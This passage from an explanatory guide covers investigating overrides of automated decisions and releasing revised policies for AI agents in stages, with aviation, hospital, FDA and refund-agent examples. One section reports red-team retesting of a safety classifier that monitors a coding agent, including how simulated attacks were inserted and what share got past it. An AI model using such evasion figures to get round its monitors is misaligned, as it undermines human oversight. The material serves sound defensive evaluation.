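In aviation, too, investigators have used people's responses to an instruction to rewrite it. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots what to do when one is dangerously close. One of its spoken instructions was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the words didn't give a direction, and the required rate appeared only on an instrument.

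Radar recordings and data from the aircraft can show both what the system instructed and what the aircraft did next. When European investigators compared the two, they found cases in which pilots had increased their vertical speed when instructed to reduce it. Suppose a pilot climbing at 2,400 feet per minute is instructed to slow to 1,000 but speeds up to 3,400. After 25 seconds at that rate, the aircraft is 1,000 feet higher than it should be, possibly at the height of the other aircraft.

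The monitoring suggested a remedy because it showed which instruction pilots were getting wrong and in which direction. A count of alerts, or even of wrong responses, wouldn't have been enough. Version 7.1 of the system, whose standard appeared in 2008, replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off", which always means a vertical speed of zero. The new instruction is easier to understand, and simpler to follow because pilots no longer have to find one of several target rates on a display. European rules required airliners to have the new version by December 2015.

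Even with monitoring data, engineers had to simulate encounters to check that levelling off wouldn't create new conflicts, and only further monitoring can show how pilots respond in service. The new version also corrected a separate fault in how the system reversed its instructions when one aircraft didn't comply. The 2002 collision over Überlingen is part of the history of that correction and shouldn't be credited with the new wording.

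Approval requests for agents can be ambiguous. If a screen asks "Stop this and continue?", some people will click "yes" to stop the action and others to continue the task. Comparing their clicks with what they do next, such as immediately undoing the result, could reveal the confusion. The company should then rewrite the question before retraining anyone.

### How investigations go wrong

The most common complaint about incident reporting is that organisations collect reports and do nothing with them. The hospital in Boston kept the doctors' angry comments for audits and didn't send them to the people who could fix the alerts. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues concluded that each alert needs someone who stays responsible for it after launch. A company should probably investigate fewer overrides than it could, and give each finding an owner, a deadline and a date for checking the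 result. It should also tell the person who reported the problem what happened, because otherwise they may not report the next one.

People tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, giving different anaesthetists different versions of the outcome. When the injury was permanent instead of temporary, the share who rated the same care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. An investigator can reduce this hindsight bias by reconstructing the screen as the reviewer saw it and asking a colleague who doesn't know the outcome what they would have done. It also helps to include some similar decisions that turned out well.

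Investigations also tend to stop at the person closest to the event. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) uses a framework from the psychologist James Reason that separates a person's immediate mistake from the conditions that made it likely. The paper treats ignoring or misreading an alert as the immediate mistake, and recommends working on the software and the organisation behind it. At the Mayo Clinic, retraining the nurses would have left in place an alert that interrupted the wrong people. A useful test is whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same. If so, replacing or warning the individual won't prevent a repeat. Someone who knowingly approves a friend's false claim should still be held responsible.

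The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of failure in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. On several shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design didn't allow for such damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed on Challenger and seven astronauts died. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which repeated departures from a standard come to seem safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

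The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A run of safe flights can therefore create false confidence, and so can approvals that loosen an agent's permission rules.

Doctors sometimes use this reasoning openly when they override an alert because the patient "has already tolerated" the drug combination. This can be a good reason, but Slight and colleagues accepted it only if five half-lives had passed, so that the newer drug had time to build up in the body. In about a fifth of the cases they checked, not enough time had passed.

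The best protection is to decide beforehand what counts as a departure and to investigate some departures even when they end well. If reviewers often let an agent issue refunds $20 above its limit, the company should either enforce the limit or raise it after a proper review. Like saved permissions, exceptions should expire. Someone outside the team should decide whether to renew them, because people who make an exception every day are the least likely to find it strange.

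### One denied refund

On 3 June, the refund company's agent proposes to refund $180 for a pair of headphones. The reviewer denies the request after nine seconds and enters "too late" as the reason. The company accepts returns for 30 days.

An investigator first checks the dates. The customer ordered the headphones on 28 April, 36 days before the request, but the parcel didn't arrive until 10 May, 24 days before the request. The company's published policy counts the refund period from delivery, so the customer was entitled to the refund and the agent was right to propose it.

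The investigator then opens the approval screen as it looked on 3 June and finds that it showed only the order date. Two colleagues who see the same screen, without knowing how the case ended, also deny the refund. Missing context, rather than a reviewer's error, caused the denial. The company should pay the customer, add the delivery date to the screen, and search earlier denials for similar cases.

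The same line in the log could have had other causes, each of which calls for a different change.

| Cause | What the investigator would have found | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong agent decision | The parcel arrived on 28 April, and the agent had the date but miscounted the days | Correct the agent's instructions or training, and keep the case as a test |
| Wrong rule | The reviewers' written rule counts from the order date, contrary to the published policy | Rewrite the rule and reopen the denials that relied on it |
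| Missing context | The delivery date existed but wasn't on the reviewer's screen | Show the date wherever someone makes the decision |
| Reviewer error | The delivery date was on the screen and the reviewer overlooked it | Make the date easier to see and check the reviewer's workload; offer training if it keeps happening |
| Justified exception | The claim met the policy, but the reviewer had just heard from the bank that it had already returned the customer's money | Keep the rule, record the exception, and look again if similar cases appear |

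A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. If the company had trained the agent on the headphone denial, the agent would have learned to refuse customers whose parcels arrive late. If the company had written a new rule for the customer whose bank had already returned the money, every later refund might have to wait for a check with the customer's bank because of one unusual case.

A mistake can also have several causes. A reviewer who spends nine seconds on a claim may be both tired and badly informed, and the investigator should ask which change would most reliably have prevented the mistake. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that similar faults recurred across hospitals, often after software upgrades or changes to the codes for drugs and tests. This is a reason to check what else changed in the week before an unusual override.

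To learn how much the missing date matters, the company has to look at more than this one case. It already knows that 20 of its 60 denials in a month were wrong. If 12 of those 20 involved late deliveries, adding the date to the screen should reduce mistaken denials to about eight and total denials to about 48. The company should also check that reviewers don't start approving claims that really are too late.

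With 12 such mistakes a month, the company would know within weeks whether the new screen worked. Repairs for rarer faults take longer to check. If a fault causes one mistaken denial a month on average, then even if the repair did nothing, there is a 5% chance of three months without one.

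## Testing and releasing a revised policy

Adding a delivery date to the approval screen is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the refund company can make the change and monitor the results. Raising the refund limit from $100 to $200 is riskier, because the agent would pay another 1,200 claims a month without anyone checking them first. It makes sense to introduce a change like this in stages. The company can test the new limit on past claims, then have the agent apply it to new claims without its decisions taking effect, then use it for some customers, and finally for everyone.

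### The written plan

The manager starts by writing down what the change should achieve. Reviewers deny 20 of the 1,200 claims each month and miss four wrongful ones. If two-thirds of these denials are right, as they were across all claims, reviewers catch about 13 wrongful claims, which with the four they miss makes about 17, or 1.4% of the total. The manager hypothesizes that the higher limit will save $6,000 a month in reviews and add at most about $2,700 in wrongful refunds, and that customers won't start making more claims.

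A review costs $5 and prevents a loss of at most $200, so the change can lose money only if more than 2.5% of the claims are wrongful. The manager uses this figure to decide in advance which results would be reason to stop the change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a live trial have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. That person shouldn't be the manager, who proposed the change and wants it to succeed.

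| Stage | Who decides whether to continue | Result that stops the change |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of last month's claims | The analyst who maintains the rules | The new rule changes the handling of any claim outside the $100 to $200 range |
| Silent run for one month | The head of finance | The live system makes a decision that doesn't follow the written rule, or an estimated 30 of the 1,200 claims are wrongful |
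| Live trial with a quarter of customers for two months | The head of finance, although anyone on the fraud team can pause it | 15 of about 600 refunds are wrongful, or claims clearly rise |
| Wider release | The head of finance, although anyone on the fraud team can pause it | Wrongful refunds between $100 and $200 cost more than $6,000 in a month |

If the company edits the rule partway through, it has a new rule that hasn't passed the earlier stages, and it should start again.

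### Replay and the silent run

In a replay, the analyst runs the new rule on last month's claims and lists every claim the rule would treat differently. The list should contain exactly 1,200. If it contains 1,260, the rule may be comparing the limit with the price before shipping. A replay catches mistakes that people miss when they read a rule, and it takes almost no effort. But it uses old data in the form the company stored it.

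In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the new rule runs on live claims and its decisions are recorded, while the old rule and the reviewers still decide the claims. This can reveal differences between live and stored data. For example, if the archive records amounts in dollars and the payment system records them in cents, the new rule would pass the replay but treat a live $150 claim as $15,000 and send it to a reviewer.

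*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a fault of this kind in a hospital. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on past images held back for testing. The researchers then ran it for five months on 150 new patients without showing the doctors its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

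The new patients were younger, so the researchers first suspected age. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, as the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They retrained the model and ran it silently on a second group of patients, where it scored above 0.90. Replaying the stored images could not have revealed this fault, because they all had the same format.

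There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how medical researchers describe and report them, so the refund company has to decide for itself what to measure. The silent run is the company's last chance to get a human decision on every claim between $100 and $200, so the company should investigate all the denials and a random sample of the approvals.

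A silent run can't show how anyone would react to the new rule, because the rule doesn't affect what happens. Like an old log, it also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal.

### A trial with real refunds

In the live trial, the company chooses a quarter of its customers at random and pays their claims of up to $200 automatically. Over two months, this should cover about 600 refunds that reviewers would otherwise have checked. Auditors investigate all of them afterwards.

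This is the first stage that can reveal a change in customers' behaviour. If the trial group makes 700 claims in this range, while the other three-quarters of customers make 1,800, claims are about 17% more common in the trial group. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. The company should then look for claims just under $200 and customers who have begun to claim repeatedly.

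The trial also measures the rate of wrongful refunds directly, though not very precisely. If auditors find eight or fewer among the 600, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.5% and can go on. If they find 15 or more, the observed rate is at least 2.5% and the company stops. If they find nine to 14, the company extends the trial. At the expected rate of 1.4%, the auditors would find eight or nine, so there is about an even chance that two months won't be enough.

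Paying real money is acceptable here because each mistake costs at most $200. For agents that can change records or start processes in other systems, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that a silent run, or a trial in which a person approves each action, may be more suitable. An agent that deletes customer records should probably never have a live trial without approvals, even one with very few customers.

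### Wider release

Some problems appear only at a larger scale. A trial with 600 refunds would probably miss a serious loss that happens once in 2,000 refunds, but six months of full release would almost certainly include one. Dishonest customers may also need time to discover the new limit and tell others. The company should therefore keep auditing a random sample and gradually raise the share of customers under the new policy.

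After the release, reviewers will see only the 800 claims above $200 and can expect to deny about 40 of them, so the override rate will rise from 3% to 5% even if the agent and the reviewers are as good as before. The company should write this prediction into the plan so that nobody mistakes the rise for a fault.

Anthropic released auto mode in stages. From 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through other companies' cloud services still had to choose it, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Releasing by type of customer limits how many people a fault can affect. It is less useful for measuring the change's effect, because programmers at large companies may do different work from people on personal plans. Choosing customers at random avoids this problem.

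### Rollback

Rollback means returning to the previous policy. Changing the limit back to $100 takes one edit, but it doesn't recover money already refunded. The company needs to decide beforehand whether to pursue customers who received wrongful refunds, and what to do with claims that the agent has approved but not yet paid.

A rollback also has to restore everything that changed together. Suppose the company had also updated the agent's instructions to promise immediate refunds of up to $200. If it restored only the permission rule, the agent would keep making promises that the rule no longer allowed. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats the whole configuration, not just the model, as what to roll back.

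Software can make it easier to test and release a revised policy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that edits and tests a copy of the active policy, never the original, so the old policy stays in force if the new one fails. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that shows administrators both the saved version of the rules and the version it is enforcing. Without this, someone who went back to an old limit and saved it might wrongly assume that the agent had stopped using the new one.

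A full rollback isn't always necessary. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes between removing a new version at once, returning it to silent running, and restricting it to lower-risk settings. If the wrongful refunds came mostly from new customers, for instance, the company could keep the $200 limit for longtime customers. Whichever option it prefers, it should practise the rollback during the live trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full deployment only after someone has tested both the rollback and the monitoring.

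### How Anthropic retested auto mode

A revised policy can do well in tests because its developers have already seen the test cases. Anthropic avoided this problem when it revised the classifier behind auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic's main fix was to give the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and what state its files are in.

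Apollo then tested the revised classifier on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set matters because a developer can fix known cases without solving the underlying problem. A classifier that memorised every shared attack would score perfectly on them but might do no better than before on new ones. The 7% figure includes the shared attacks, so the results on the held-out set alone are better evidence that the fix generalises. That evidence is still limited, because Apollo produced both sets and its held-out attacks may resemble the shared ones more than other people's attacks would.

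The revised classifier also missed some attacks that the old one had caught. Suppose the held-out set contained 1,000 attacks and the old classifier missed 12% of them. The revised one would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the other 880, which would cancel nearly a third of the gain. An average miss rate doesn't show this, so a company should compare the old and new policies case by case and read the cases that got worse. Anthropic's account of the retest also doesn't include how often the revised classifier wrongly blocks harmless actions, which matters because a classifier can catch more attacks simply by blocking more of everything.

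The 7% is a share of attacks, not of all actions, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. If one ordinary action in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier missed 7% of those, about one action in 140,000 would be harmful and get through. But the classifier could well miss more than 7% of ordinary harmful actions, because ordinary mistakes look different from attacks. In Anthropic's two other tests, versions of the classifier missed 11% and 17% of the bad actions.

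The refund company could hold out cases in the same way. After investigating 200 old claims, it could give 100 to the person who writes the new rule and leave the other 100 with the auditors. The auditors should report only overall results until they stop using that set for testing. If the rule's author learns which held-out cases failed and revises the rule to fix those too, the company will need new cases for the next test.

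### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical regulation has a formal version of the written plan. The maker of an AI medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises it, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application.

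The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should describe each change, the methods for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails the criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the result and doesn't make the change. The final test data must be kept separate from the development data, as in Apollo's retest.

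One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Under the maker's plan for retraining it, the new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. If the retrained software also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the maker can't advertise this under the plan, because prediction is a new use and the plan contains no test for it.

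Under the guidance, makers should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, to prevent a slow decline. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing a test.

The current version of the guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, keeps the three-part plan. It also includes example scenarios and a flowchart for deciding how to handle a change, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan doesn't give makers general permission to let a device keep learning by itself or to replace its model without restriction.

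Imvaria's Fibresolve is one device with an authorised plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA cleared the device with its plan on 7 November 2025 (FDA, 2025). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if any of these is missing.

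The study tested both versions of the software on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required ruling out a drop of more than 10 percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears).

| | First version | Second version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
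| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed, which is good evidence that it isn't much worse than the first on these patients, but only weak evidence that it is better. It detected the disease in 37 patients, compared with 34 for the first version. Imvaria's staff took part in the study, which used the same 300 patients the company had used to validate the first version.

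*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. The study's researchers call this a missed opportunity and say that unidentified barriers remain.

For an agent, a similar plan could let the company's analyst set the refund limit anywhere between $50 and $200, as long as the new limit passed the agreed tests. A limit of $500, or permission to close customers' accounts, would need a new decision by the head of finance. The company would compare every new limit with both the original limit and the one it replaces. A plan like this would suit permission rules that a system learns for itself, because people would approve the boundaries and the tests even if they didn't approve each adjustment.

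Medical devices have two advantages over most agents. An outside regulator reviews the plan for a device, whereas a company would usually approve its own plan for an agent. Fibresolve's testers also had good evidence of the right answers, including tissue from surgery for 94.7% of patients, while an override log often contains only a reviewer's opinion. A company should therefore test a revised policy against cases that have been investigated. It should also suspend the plan when it replaces the agent's model.

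### Does loosening a rule need more evidence than tightening it?

A common argument is that a company should demand more evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it, because a rule that is too loose can cause harm, while one that is too strict seems only to waste time. The strength of this argument depends on how serious each mistake is and whether the company can undo it.

Restoring review after a single wrong deletion works well for an agent that deletes old backups. Suppose a review costs $5, and deleting a backup that someone needs costs $50,000 because nobody can recover it. If reviewers catch every mistake, review is worth its cost when more than one proposed deletion in 10,000 is wrong. The company would need about 30,000 clean cases to show that the rate is lower than that, but a single wrong deletion among the first 1,000 suggests a rate ten times that high. Restoring review while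 someone investigates costs only $5 per deletion.

The break-even rate is one in 10,000 for both loosening and tightening the rule. Loosening needs more evidence because it is hard to prove that a disaster is rarer than that. Loosening the rule also ends the reviews that could reveal a mistake.

The argument fails when waiting is expensive. For example, an agent that locks customers' accounts when it detects signs of theft might lock 100 accounts a month, 90 of them correctly. A wrong lock costs $50, and the company can reverse it with a phone call. If a person had to approve each lock, the average delay would be two hours, and a thief would take $150 in that time.

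| Cost per month | Agent locks accounts at once | A person approves each lock |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong locks | $500 | $0 |
| Thefts during the delay | $0 | $13,500 |
| Reviews | $0 | $500 |
| Total | $500 | $14,000 |

Even with perfect reviewers, requiring approval would be worthwhile only if more than about 77% of the locks were wrong. In this case, the company needs strong evidence to tighten the rule. If it already required approval, it could drop the requirement once it knew that a quarter of the locks were right.

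Workarounds can have the same effect. Suppose an automatic filter misses 11% of dangerous commands, and a stricter one misses only 5% but interrupts people more. If the interruptions lead people to switch off the stricter filter in 10% of sessions, and dangerous commands are as common in those sessions as in the rest, 14.5% of dangerous commands will get through. The stricter filter lets more through than the old one if people switch it off in more than about 6% of sessions.

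A tighter rule also needs testing, unless the company is responding to an emergency. Penn Medicine's near-complete block on prescribing a risky pair of drugs together delayed treatment for four patients. In the gateway described in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, a new usage limit counts usage from earlier in the current period, so it can block people as soon as it is switched on. Administrators therefore first run new limits silently or with a small group.

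For the refund company, both mistakes are fairly cheap, but testing also costs money. The higher limit should save at least $3,300 a month after subtracting wrongful refunds. The silent run postpones all of that saving for a month, and the live trial postpones three-quarters of it for two more months, so testing costs about $8,300 in total. Testing is worth that much if there is a one in ten chance that an immediate release would attract more than $83,000 in false claims, or over 400 of them, before anyone noticed. A loss that large seems unlikely if the company audits refunds every week and can restore the old limit within an hour. In that case, it could reasonably cut the silent run to a week, which is long enough to find a fault in the data, and concentrate on the live trial.
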